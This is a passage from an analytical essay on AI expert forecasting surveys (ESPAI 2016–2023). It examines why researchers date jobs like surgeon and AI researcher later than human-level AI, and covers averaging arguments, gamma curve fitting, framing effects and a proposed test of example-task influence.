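In 2016 researchers dated the surgeon's job to 2053, eight years before HLMI in 2061. By 2023 they had moved HLMI to 2047, which would have put the surgeon six years after HLMI even if the surgeon's date hadn't changed. The actual gap is larger because researchers moved the surgeon's date later between 2016 and 2022 and only partly moved it back in 2023.

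It is less certain when the forecast date for surgeons became later than the date for HLMI. The surgeon date in the 2023 edition was later than 2053. If it had moved by about six years since 2022, as the trimmed mean did, the 2022 date was around 2059 or later, compared with 2060 for HLMI. The surgeon date was therefore probably about the same as the HLMI date or already later in 2022, and the gap widened by about 6.6 years in 2023 because the HLMI date moved more.

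For the job of AI researcher, by contrast, the reversal became smaller, because the trimmed mean fell by 21.8 years, 9.3 more than HLMI's. In the ranking by size of change, the group forecast for AI researcher also fell by more than HLMI's 13 years. But the confidence interval for AI researcher is wide and overlaps most of the interval for HLMI, so although the reversal was smaller in the 2023 sample, researchers in general may not have brought the two dates closer together.

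Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast lead of publishable theorems over HLMI shrank by about 12.6 years. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. If the group forecast for theorems changed as little as the trimmed mean, theorems were about 15 years ahead of HLMI in 2022 and two years ahead in 2023. The forecast dates for both moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, but the shift for theorems seems to have happened before 2022, and the shift for HLMI almost entirely after it.

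The expected date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier while the date for proving theorems did not change. This is strange because HLMI means machines that do every task better than people, including proving theorems, which researchers in 2016 had treated as the hardest task on the list. A researcher who now expects HLMI 12 years sooner should usually expect the hard tasks sooner too. The exception is someone who already expected machines to prove theorems long before HLMI, and who thought in 2022 that some other kind of work would hold machines back. That person could change their mind about the other work and keep the same date for theorems. Physical work would be the natural candidate, but the date for surgeons moved only half as far as the date for HLMI, and the date for folding laundry moved by 0.7 years.

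The wider recruitment in 2023 does not explain these shifts. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% years for HLMI, surgeons, AI researchers and publishable theorems each differed by less than half a year between the original conferences and the new venues. For FAOL the difference was 6.3 years, still small compared with the 48-year fall in its 50% year.

### The 2024 edition

AI Impacts' report on the fourth edition is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon". The report now appears on the project's home page, with a short description that includes no 50% year for HLMI, FAOL or any specific item.

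Its subtitle contains the phrase "sooner than we thought", but the description doesn't specify which dates moved, and the number of reversals depends on that. If the date for HLMI moved earlier by just over two years more than the date for publishable theorems, theorems would be dated later than HLMI, and the survey would contain a reversal for a task that HLMI strictly implies. If the task dates moved as far as HLMI's or further, theorems would still be dated before HLMI. The Millennium Prize problem might be too, since it was the closest to HLMI of the three reversed items in 2023.

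### How many items are reversed

In 2016, one of the 36 specific items had a later date than HLMI. In 2022, one of 36 did, or two if the surgeon's date was already later than HLMI. In 2023, three of 43 did: the Millennium Prize problem, the surgeon and the AI researcher.

Part of the increase comes from a change in the questions. The Millennium Prize item was new in 2023, so nobody knows whether respondents would have dated it later than HLMI in earlier editions. Among the 36 items in all three editions, the count rose from one to two, and the new one is surgeon.

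The AI researcher is the only task or job dated later than HLMI in every edition with published dates, and it is the one dated furthest past HLMI each time. This held both when HLMI's date barely changed and when it moved 13 years earlier.

In all three editions, every item dated later than HLMI is one that HLMI only arguably implies or does not imply. The tasks that HLMI strictly implies, such as wiring a house or writing a machine-learning paper, are all dated earlier than HLMI. The jobs of surgeon and AI researcher, which FAOL strictly implies, are both dated earlier than FAOL in all three editions.

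The late date for AI researchers fits the answers respondents gave when Grace and colleagues asked them to name one of the last occupations that would become automatable. In 2023 the most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which is similar to the respondents' own. Life, physical and social science followed with 77, then health care, which includes surgeons, with 56.

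## How many individual researchers contradict themselves?

In the 2023 averages, researchers date the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher later than HLMI. The averages don't show how many individual researchers hold that view, and a group can look consistent on average even if most of its members contradict themselves.

Average forecasts can be consistent even when most of the researchers contradict themselves. Suppose ten researchers each estimate the chance of HLMI by 2045 and the chance that AI can prove publishable theorems by 2045. Eight of them give HLMI 50% and theorems 45%, which is a contradiction because HLMI includes the ability to prove such theorems. The other two give HLMI 10% and theorems 90%. The averages are then 42% for HLMI and 54% for theorems, which is the right order.

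The opposite cannot happen. If everyone in a group is consistent, the group's average has the right order too.

### Averaging cannot create a reversal

Take any date, and let H₁ be the first person's probability that HLMI has arrived by then. Let B₁ be the same person's probability for a specific item that HLMI implies, and number the other people in the same way up to n. A consistent person gives the item at least as high a probability as HLMI, so B₁ ≥ H₁, B₂ ≥ H₂ and so on. Adding up these inequalities and dividing by n gives

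(B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ) / n ≥ (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

This holds for every date, so the item's average curve never runs below HLMI's and reaches 50% no later than HLMI's does.

The same is true of medians. For any percentage, everyone who gives HLMI more than that percentage also gives the item more than that percentage, so the item's median cannot be lower. The one exception is that the curves AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers can cross even when the answers themselves are in order.

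Disagreement among researchers therefore does not explain the reversals. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. But if HLMI implies FAOL, a consistent researcher who gives FAOL almost no chance by 2100 must also give HLMI almost no chance by then, so consistent sceptics would lower both averages without pushing the FAOL average below the HLMI average.

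### The fewest people who could produce a gap

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of contradictions. Suppose that at some date the average probability for HLMI is higher than the average for the item by an amount d. Each person contributes their own difference, H minus B, and d is the average of these differences. Consistent people contribute zero or less. People with reversed answers contribute something positive, but never more than 100 percentage points, which is the difference for someone who is certain of HLMI and certain that the item will not have arrived. If s is the share of people with reversed answers at that date, then

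d ≤ s × 100 points

so the share must be at least d. If the average is 50% for HLMI and 35% for the job of AI researcher, at least 15% of people have reversed answers.

The true share is usually far higher than that minimum. It would be exactly 15% only if every one of those people gave HLMI 100% and the job 0%, while everyone else gave the two equal chances, and few people answer like that. If people with reversed answers give HLMI 30 points more than the job on average, a 15-point gap requires at least 15 / 30, or half the group, to have reversed answers. The minimum also covers only one date, and some people may have reversed answers only at other dates.

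### When different people gave the two dates

The argument so far compares two answers from the same people, but nobody dated both HLMI and the job of AI researcher. Because researchers were randomly assigned to date either HLMI or the jobs, the HLMI group's average estimates what the other group would have said about HLMI. The minimum therefore applies to researchers in general. At least that share would give reversed answers if each of them could take both versions of the survey, forgetting the first before taking the second.

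Chance differences between the groups add only a little error to the 2023 estimate. Probabilities lie between 0 and 100%, so the standard deviation of people's answers is at most 50 points. With 1,714 people in one group and 774 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their averages is at most 2.2 points. Two groups with the same views would differ by more than about 4 points at most about one time in twenty. In 2016, when 259 people dated HLMI and 97 dated FAOL, the same calculation gives a gap of almost 12 points.

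Skipped questions add some more uncertainty. About 10% of respondents skipped the question about AI researchers. If they had all answered that early automation was certain, an average of 50% would rise to about 55%.

The larger problem is that the questions were worded differently, and the argument only works if both groups had the same thing in mind. Only the HLMI group was told to assume no major disruption to science, and only the FAOL group had just given dates for five jobs. Someone who answered differently for these reasons would count towards the minimum, even though their beliefs need not conflict.

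### What the 2023 answers imply

Adamczewski reported averages of the raw answers for HLMI and FAOL. The table gives the averages for people who filled in probabilities for set years. These averages don't depend on a fitted curve.

| Chance of arrival within | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% | 12.3 points |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% | 22.4 points |
| 40 years | 54.6% | 24.7% at most | 29.9 points at least |

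The 24.7% in the last row is the FAOL figure for 50 years, the longest horizon in that question. The average for 40 years can't be higher.

At least 30% of researchers would therefore give HLMI a better chance than FAOL of arriving within 40 years. Each framing went to about half of the respondents, so chance could explain a gap of about 6 points, far less than 30.

The answer from the fitted curves is similar. By Adamczewski's reading, the probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, when the probability of FAOL is still below 20%. In 2110, HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%. The gap is about 30 points at both dates.

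The spread of the answers gives a slightly higher minimum. About 85% of the people who dated HLMI gave it at least a 4% chance of arriving within 20 years, and at least half of those who dated FAOL gave it at most a 2% chance. If the two groups are interchangeable, at least 85 + 50 − 100 = 35% of researchers would give HLMI at least 4% and FAOL at most 2%.

The answers from people who filled in years give the same figure. About 85% of them said HLMI would reach an even chance within 50 years, and at least half said FAOL would take 70 years or more to do so. At least 35% would therefore date FAOL 20 years or more after HLMI. With groups of this size, the true minimum could be five or six points higher or lower.

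These are minimums, and the published figures don't rule out a share close to 100%. The answers for FAOL are later than those for HLMI throughout the distribution, so it is possible that nearly everyone would put FAOL after HLMI.

Whether all these researchers contradict themselves depends on whether "every task" covers whole jobs. The calculation shows that at least a third of researchers either contradict themselves or do not treat "every task" and "every job" as the same achievement, so a few outliers do not explain the gap.

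For single jobs and tasks, the minimum is lower:

- **AI researcher.** The 50% year is somewhere between 2053 and 2116. HLMI's curve stands at roughly 55% at the early end of that range and 80% at the late end, so between about 5% and 30% of researchers, at the least, would have reversed answers. A gap of 5 points could come from chance or skipped questions, and one of 30 points could not.
- **Surgeon.** The date is at least six years after HLMI's and earlier than the AI researcher's. The minimum is therefore again about 5% or more, and lower than for the AI researcher.
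- **Millennium Prize problem.** Grace and colleagues put this 27 years away, against 24 for HLMI. HLMI's curve rises by about a point a year around that time, so the gap is about three points. Only about 250 people dated the problem, and chance alone could produce twice that gap. This reversal is therefore almost no evidence about individuals, even before one asks whether HLMI implies the item.
- **Publishable theorems.** The average for theorems reaches 50% before HLMI's, so at that point the minimum is zero. As with the ten invented researchers, most respondents could still have contradicted themselves.

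### Pairs of dates from the same person

Counting contradictions directly requires people who dated both milestones. The table lists the possible pairs of milestones in the 2023 edition, with an estimate of how many people answered both questions.

| Pair | People who dated both | Must the item come first or at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI and one particular task | About 150 to 170 | Yes for most tasks, including theorems and wiring |
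| FAOL and one particular task | About 70 to 80 | Yes for wiring, arguable for theorems |
| FAOL and each of the four occupations | Up to 774 | Yes |
| FAOL and the occupation the respondent named as among the last | Up to 774 | Yes |
| HLMI and any occupation | Nobody | Arguable |
| HLMI and FAOL | Nobody | Arguable |

The estimates for tasks assume that random assignment spread the tasks evenly across both groups. Each task received about 250 answers, and 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave a valid answer on HLMI, so an estimated 250 × 1,714 / 2,778 = 154 people dated both theorems and HLMI. Leaving out respondents who gave no valid answer to either general question raises the estimate to about 170. The same two calculations for FAOL give 70 and 78.

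Both groups seem to have dated tasks, judging by the number of answers per task and the overall total. One HLMI answer from each of 1,714 people, six answers from each of the 774 people in the FAOL group and 250 answers for each of the 39 tasks add up to 16,108, about 2% fewer than the 16,437 answers that Grace and colleagues kept after exclusions.

About 150 people is enough for a rough answer on a single task. If 30% of them dated theorems after HLMI, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Pooling the tasks that HLMI strictly implies would narrow it considerably, since there should be about 6,000 cases where one person dated both HLMI and some task. The 2016 edition is too small for this, because only 31 people dated theorems that year and, by the same reasoning, about 23 of them also dated HLMI.

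The FAOL group offers a cleaner test. These respondents dated five occupations and then FAOL under the same definition of an automatable occupation, and neither question had a clause about disruption. This gives up to 3,870 comparisons, and the rule applies strictly to all of them.

### The count that is missing

There seems to be no published count of respondents who dated a task or job later than a general milestone that implies it. Grace and colleagues don't report one, and Adamczewski's reanalysis compares whole distributions of answers without comparing the dates each person gave.

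The closest published figures are for a simpler mistake, giving a probability that falls as time goes on. Of the people who answered milestone questions, 5.3% were excluded for this in 2022 and 7.5% in 2023. The mistake is easy to spot because it involves three numbers for a single milestone. Contradictions between milestones are presumably more common, because a respondent has to remember an earlier answer to avoid them.

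One published average implies that somebody contradicted themselves. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected, on average, that the job of AI researcher would be automated about five years after FAOL. If the same people answered both questions, at least one of them must have dated the job after FAOL, because the average could not be reversed if everyone were consistent. But a gap this small could also come from the fitted curves or from someone who answered only one of the questions. Even without these problems, the average would prove only that at least one person contradicted themselves.

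Anyone could use the anonymised 2023 answers to count the researchers who contradict themselves, working from the numbers they typed instead of the fitted curves. Respondents who gave years contradict themselves if any of their three numbers for the job of AI researcher is higher than the corresponding number for FAOL. Respondents who gave probabilities do so if any of the three is lower.

Comparing a task with HLMI takes slightly more care at the last horizon, which is 50 years for tasks and 40 for HLMI. Someone who gives a task a lower chance within 50 years than HLMI within 40 has certainly contradicted themselves, but someone who gives both the same chance has not.

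Ties will be common because people like round numbers. Equal answers should not count as contradictions, since two milestones may arrive on the same day. But many ties carry no information. At least half of the people who gave probabilities for FAOL put it at 0% within ten years, and no job can have a lower chance than that, so they could not have contradicted themselves at that horizon whatever they thought about AI researchers. A fair count would therefore also give the share of contradictions among people whose FAOL answers made one possible.

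"Never" answers need separate treatment. In 2023 Grace and colleagues replaced them with 100 million years, which is probably why the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Three such answers among roughly 390 would produce a mean of that size. Someone who answers "never" to both questions is consistent, but answering "never" for AI researchers and 200 years for FAOL is the largest contradiction possible. In the 2022 data, "never" was replaced with the longest time any other respondent gave, so it could tie with a real date, and a count for that year should use the original text of the answers.

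Some contradictions will be slips. A researcher who thinks AI research will be the last job to be automated should give it the same dates as FAOL, but might type 60 years for one and 50 for the other a minute later. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that survey researchers have found for at least 75 years that about 25% of people change their answer when asked the same question twice. If a quarter of the researchers who think AI research will be automated last gave different dates, and half of those put AI research after FAOL, about 12% would contradict themselves without holding contradictory beliefs. The figure may well be higher in this survey, where people type three numbers per question. Counting reversals of more than, say, ten years or ten percentage points separately would filter out many of the slips. The organisers could also measure the problem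 by asking a few hundred respondents to date the same milestone twice.

The result also depends on whether one counts comparisons or people. Each member of the FAOL group has five chances to contradict themselves. If 10% of comparisons were contradictions and these were independent, 41% of people would have at least one. The actual share would probably be smaller, because careless people would contradict themselves several times each.

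If very few people in the FAOL group dated a job later than FAOL, careless answering would be a poor explanation for the late date of the AI researcher's job, and the difference between the HLMI and FAOL questions would be the more likely cause. If a third of them did so, with the two questions only minutes apart, it would be hard to conclude much from the order of any two dates in the survey.

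## Whether the calculation or the questionnaire produces the pattern

To produce the published dates, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then average the curves for each milestone. Averaging cannot put two milestones in the wrong order if every person's curves are in the right order, but the fitting can reverse them because a fitted curve does not always pass through that person's answers. Some reversals could therefore appear even if nobody contradicted themselves. Others could come from the questionnaire, since the people who dated jobs read different questions from the people who dated HLMI.

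### Fitting a curve to three answers

The curves all belong to the gamma family, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve, a shape k and a scale θ (in years). The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. Every curve starts at zero on the day of the survey. If k is large, the curve stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. If k is 1 or less, it rises fastest at the start. For each person and milestone, the software looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the years that go with them:

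(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

A curve with two adjustable numbers can go through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski compared the fitted curves with the answers and found that the typical fit is acceptable, but more than 15% of fits are extremely poor. When a curve cannot match all three answers, it tends to go through two and miss the third. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%.

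In Adamczewski's examples from the fixed-probabilities framing, only the answer for 10% or 90% is neglected in the fitting. So when people fill in years, the fitting barely changes the year they give for a 50% chance, and it can hardly reverse the order of two such years.

People who fill in probabilities never type a 50% year, so the curve has to supply it. An invented respondent shows how this can go wrong:

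| | AI researcher | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 20% | 10% |
| Chance within 50 years | 40% | 40% |
| 50% year from the fitted curve | about 68 years away | about 59 years away |

This respondent is consistent, because they give the single job at least as high a chance as all jobs together at every horizon. Yet the fitted curves date the single job nine years later than all jobs. The chance for AI researchers grows slowly and steadily from the start, and its curve continues that way. The chance for FAOL starts at zero and catches up, so its curve is still climbing steeply at 50 years and overtakes the curve for AI researchers.

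### Beyond the last horizon

The invented reversal arises after the last horizon, where there are no more answers to constrain the curve. Many of the real FAOL dates lie there too. In the 2023 fixed-years group, the median answer for FAOL within 50 years was 10%, so most of these people's answers don't show when they would put the chance at 50%. For HLMI, the median answer within 40 years was 50%, so the answers do show this for about half of that group.

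Extrapolating this far makes the result very sensitive to small changes in low probabilities. For someone who gives the median FAOL answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, the best-fitting curve reaches 50% after about 150 years. If the same person had answered 1% instead of 2% for the 20-year horizon, the curve would reach 50% after about 120 years. The slightly more sceptical answer brings the date thirty years closer because a lower start makes the rise to 10% steeper.

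For these reasons Heninger does not trust the dates after 2100 and would round "2116" to "maybe never". He also points out that every fitted curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method assumes everyone believes the milestone will arrive someday.

### "Never"

A few respondents answered "never." Grace and colleagues replaced that answer with different numbers of years in 2022 and 2023, and they report that their results did not depend on the value they chose. This makes sense for a person who answers "never" to all three questions, because that person's curve stays at zero for the next few centuries whether the replacement is ten thousand years or the 100 million used in 2023.

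The treatment matters more for someone who answers "never" only at 90%. Suppose a person gives FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 200 years, and says the chance will never reach 90%. The best-fitting curve goes through the first two answers but reaches 90% after about 530 years, despite the person's "never".

"Never" answers are too rare to explain much. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities group, the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 1.01 million years for FAOL and 457,000 years for HLMI. Roughly 390 people answered about FAOL and 875 about HLMI, so about four "never" answers in each group would produce those means. The rule change between 2022 and 2023 therefore can't have contributed much to the fall in the FAOL date, though it makes the raw means useless for comparing the two editions.

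### The 40-year horizon

The last of the three fixed horizons is mistakenly 40 years for HLMI but 50 for everything else, which can push the other items later. Suppose someone thinks a task and HLMI are about equally far off, pays little attention to the exact horizons, and answers 10%, 30% and 60% for both. On a straight line between the last two answers, HLMI reaches 50% after 33 years and the task after 40, so the mismatch alone puts the task almost seven years after HLMI.

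Only half of the respondents saw fixed years, and most of them presumably read the numbers, so the effect on the group forecast must be much smaller. Even if everyone in that half behaved this way, the combined date would move by about three years, roughly the gap between the forecasts for HLMI (24 years) and for solving a Millennium Prize problem (27 years).

### Other ways of calculating the dates

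Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with new code, changing one step at a time. One change was to replace the original measure of misfit with a logarithmic one. The original counts a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere, although going from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of belief than going from 50% to 55%. The logarithmic measure gives more weight to misses near 0% and 100%, which prevents fits that disregard one of the answers. Adamczewski also tried other standard families of curves, such as the Weibull, and "flexible" curves that go through all three answers exactly.

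Neither change moved the group forecasts much, which suggests that the errors from poor fits mostly cancel out when hundreds of curves are averaged. The result is weaker support for dates beyond the last horizon, because even a flexible curve that matches all three answers is an extrapolation there.

Using the median person's probability at each date instead of the average made a bigger difference. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations, the median curve starts below the average curve and later overtakes it. This is because a minority of enthusiasts raises the average at early dates and a minority of sceptics lowers it at later ones, while the median is not affected by how extreme either minority is.

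The table gives Adamczewski's dates, in which the 50% year for FAOL is 2110. Grace and colleagues published 2116.

| 2023 group forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The dates 2110 and 2116 come from nominally the same method, so the six-year gap is a warning that small details of the calculation can move the result. Grace and colleagues saw a similar but smaller shift in the 2022 HLMI date, which moved from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and better data cleaning. Such details matter more for FAOL because its curve is so flat. It rises 30 percentage points in the 59 years before 2110, or half a point a year, and then takes another 733 years to rise the next 30. A change of two percentage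 points would move the FAOL date by at least four years, and possibly by several decades, while it would move the HLMI date by between one and four years.

The order of HLMI and FAOL does not depend on these choices. With flexible curves and the median, Adamczewski's 50% years for the two questions are very close to those Grace and colleagues published, so the gap in the middle of the range remains about as wide.

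### The combined date of 2073

Adamczewski then pools the answers to the two questions because he considers them two framings of the same event. Fewer people dated FAOL, so the calculation draws repeatedly from their answers until both questions have equal weight. In the pooled group, the median person's probability reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

Part of the reason for pooling is practical, since a single combined figure would prevent writers from choosing the question whose answer suits them. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

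The combined date also hides most of the problem that the reversals raise. A Millennium Prize solution in 2050 comes long before 2073, and the dates for the surgeon and the AI researcher, which lie between 2053 and 2116, could fall on either side of it. But pooling HLMI answers with other people's FAOL answers does not make the researchers who put surgeons after "every task" any more consistent. If the two questions describe the same event, 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right. It is the date of neither event if respondents understood the questions as describing different ones.

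### Which reversals would survive a different method

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is visible in the answers before anyone fits a curve, so no reasonable method will remove it. This is less certain for the other cases.

| 2023 comparison | Size | Would it survive a change of method? |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL after HLMI | 69 years | Yes, because the raw answers show it |
| AI researcher after HLMI | 6 to 69 years | Probably, because it appears in all three editions, though its size depends on extrapolation |
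| Surgeon after HLMI | At least 6 years | Uncertain |
| Millennium Prize problem after HLMI | 3 years | Doubtful, because the mistake in the horizons might account for all of it |
| Publishable theorems before HLMI | 2 years | Doubtful, because a small change could put theorems after HLMI |

The last row would matter most, because HLMI necessarily includes the ability to produce publishable theorems. A different method could reverse an order that is now correct. Correcting the horizons should have the opposite effect, because it would move the task dates earlier relative to HLMI.

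Anyone can now check the uncertain rows. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the new code is open to everyone, and Adamczewski includes the 2023 answers with it. The simplest check, which needs no curves, would use only the people who filled in years and compare the median number of years they entered for a 50% chance of automating surgeons with the median answer of 20 years for HLMI.

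### Two ways of asking for a date

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to forecast HLMI by filling in either probabilities or years. Those who filled in probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, and those who filled in years put it 17 years away. The two groups (837 and 875 people) had no reason to differ in their beliefs, so the gap is an effect of the framing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

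The effect also appears for single jobs. Adamczewski's example is retail salespeople. In the group that filled in probabilities, the median person gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the group that filled in years, 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043 or sooner. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight.

A difference of 17 years is far larger than the three years between HLMI and the Millennium Prize problem or the two years between theorems and HLMI, and it may well be larger than the surgeon's gap. If swapping the blanks in a question moves the answer by 17 years, the order of two milestones a few years apart is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

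The framing does not necessarily explain the small reversals, because each respondent keeps the same framing throughout and every published date combines both framings. Framing could reverse the order of two milestones only if it moved one date later by more than the other. That could happen with hard milestones, because the fixed-years group gives few answers about the distant future and the fitted curve supplies the rest. The surgeon's reversal may appear in only one framing.

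For HLMI and FAOL, the reversal holds in both. These are the median answers in 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Among people who filled in years for HLMI, the median answer was 50 years for a 90% chance. Among those who filled in years for FAOL, it was 70 years for only a 50% chance. There is still a 30-year gap if we use the framing that gives later dates for HLMI and the one that gives earlier dates for FAOL, since the median answers then reach 50% after 40 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

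Changing "every task" to "all occupations" moves the answers much more than changing from years to probabilities. Among people who filled in years, the change to "all occupations" makes the typical wait 3.5 times as long, while switching the framing of HLMI only doubles it.

### Why jobs come so late

Because respondents were randomly assigned to date either jobs or HLMI, the two groups differed in scepticism only by chance, so the cause must lie in the questions or in how people read them. Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They offer several guesses in their preprint, based partly on pilot sessions. According to AI Impacts, test respondents in these sessions took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. One guess is that people expected a disruption to science, but this would require many of them to think a catastrophe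 very likely. The other guesses concern what people had in mind when they answered.

Before respondents date FAOL, they date five jobs, including one they expect to be among the last to become automatable. To be consistent, they cannot date FAOL earlier than that job. The HLMI group gets no prompt to think of the hardest task in the world before dating "every task", and people may forget the hard cases without one.

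The changes between editions fit this account. Between 2022 and 2023, the trimmed means for FAOL and the self-chosen last occupation both moved more than 30 years closer, while HLMI's moved only 12. FAOL forecasts seem to move with forecasts for the last job people can think of, although the confidence intervals are wide.

Examples can have large effects on numerical guesses. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than others. The effect here should be far smaller, because the AI researchers are more used to numbers and the four jobs contain no odds, but even a far smaller effect could explain a factor of 3.5.

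This account works for FAOL but less well for the single occupations. Respondents give dates for the example occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, before they name a last occupation. The late dates for those two would have to come from the job titles, which may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

People's choices of the last occupation to be automated suggest that they don't count only mental work as tasks, since that would lead them to date manual jobs late. Of the five most common categories in 2023, only health care involves much manual work, and construction and repair are not among them.

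Some respondents may have dated adoption, the point when machines actually replace people. That would give later dates to every job with many workers, strong unions or safety rules, and truck driving has all three in many countries. Yet the 2023 forecast puts truck drivers between two tasks that Grace and colleagues place about 12 years away. Researchers thinking of replacing whole fleets would probably have allowed more time. So if adoption explains anything, it more likely explains the date for FAOL, which a single protected job can delay, than the dates for individual occupations.

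In the discussion of Heninger's essay, one reader suggested that some respondents give very late FAOL dates because they refuse to consider that AI could take control. Automating everything includes automating managers, generals and governments, and many people think of AI as a tool that a person always directs. Competition would make it hard to stop just short of full automation. A company that automated every position except the chief executive's would be slowed by that one person, and a fully automated rival could push it out of the market.

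"Every task" includes governing and managing, so the same reluctance should delay HLMI too. The explanation therefore also has to assume that a list of occupations makes people think of presidents and executives, while a list of tasks does not. Some people did have management in mind, since it was the fourth most common category for the last occupation, with 49 answers. But the reluctance doesn't explain why surgeons are dated late, since a robot surgeon doesn't take control of anything. The 2023 data allow a partial test. If the explanation is right, people who think humans are likely to lose control of AI should give earlier FAOL dates than people who think it unlikely, and the two groups' HLMI dates should differ less.

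In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents have a sense that things will keep developing at a normal pace. Someone with that sense might estimate when each job will be automated from how quickly machines have been learning that kind of work, and forget that machines able to do every task would speed up progress on the remaining jobs. Yet when asked directly, respondents do expect faster progress, with a median answer in both 2022 and 2023 of an 80% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within thirty years of HLMI. People who believe this should not expect automating the remaining jobs to take another seven decades. Perhaps they believe it but do not use it when they answer the question about surgeons on another page, which is easy to imagine in a survey that takes fifteen minutes.

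Several of these causes may contribute together, but Heninger finds none of them a completely satisfactory explanation. His best guess is that the pattern has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be.

### Heninger's test

Heninger suspects that people are unsure what "all tasks" contains and treat the tasks they have just seen as typical. Most of the 39 tasks look easy next to surgery or AI research. In 2023 the group forecast put only six of them more than ten years away. Someone who dates four tasks at random has about a 50% chance of seeing none of those six:

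(33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.50

About 80% of respondents would see neither publishable theorems nor the Millennium Prize problems. If they take "every task" to mean "everything like the examples", an early date for HLMI is unsurprising.

The proposed test is to compare the HLMI dates of people who saw different tasks. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, so the data already exist and only the analysis remains to be done. If the examples matter, people whose hardest task was fairly easy should give earlier HLMI dates than people who were asked about the Millennium Prize problems.

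The analysis has to rank the tasks by the group's forecast rather than by each person's own answers. A pessimist dates everything late, so people who give late dates for their four tasks will also give a late date for HLMI, whether or not the tasks influenced them. Ranking by the group's forecast avoids this problem because chance alone decides who sees a hard task.

The sample is large enough to find a substantial effect. Of the people who filled in probabilities for HLMI, about 420 should have seen at least one of the six hard tasks, and about 420 should have seen none. The standard error of the difference between their average probabilities is then at most 50 × √(2/420), or about 3.5 points, so a difference of 7 points would be distinguishable from chance. The gap between HLMI and FAOL at the 20-year horizon is 22 points, so the test could detect an effect a third as large.

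There is already some evidence against a strong effect. In the 2022 questionnaire, the single tasks came several steps after the HLMI question, so they could not have influenced the HLMI answers. FAOL was almost four times as far away as HLMI in both 2022 and 2023, although the organisers had changed the order of some questions in between. If the tasks did come first in 2023 and pulled HLMI much closer, the ratio should have grown, unless something else offset it. The 2022 answers also provide a control for the test, because any difference in HLMI answers that year between people given easy tasks and people given hard ones would have to be a coincidence or a mistake in the analysis.

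Heninger concedes that even if the examples do influence people, this does not settle which of the two dates deserves more trust. The test also would not measure the effect of the occupations, since everyone in the FAOL group saw the same four. To measure that, the organisers would need to ask a random half of the group about FAOL before mentioning any particular job. Heninger also suggests asking some people about both HLMI and FAOL. If people who are asked about FAOL before the four jobs still put it several decades after HLMI, the jobs are not responsible, and the difference must come from the definitions or from the word "occupation".

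## Other expert surveys that asked about both single tasks and general AI

A survey can reveal a reversal only if respondents date both a general milestone and something that milestone implies. Several other surveys of AI experts come close to ESPAI in this respect. But most of them describe general AI as machines doing "most" or "almost all" of what people do, so an expert can consistently date any one task later than general AI.

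### More than 90% of tasks

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences in late 2019 and early 2020, and analysed forecasts from 296 of them. Each person forecast dates for a general milestone and for three of 22 single tasks, 18 of which came from the 2016 ESPAI. The list includes no occupations, so it cannot show whether these researchers would also date the jobs of AI researcher or surgeon later than general AI.

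The general milestone is reached when machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks are those in the O*NET database. The group forecast is a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by 2060.

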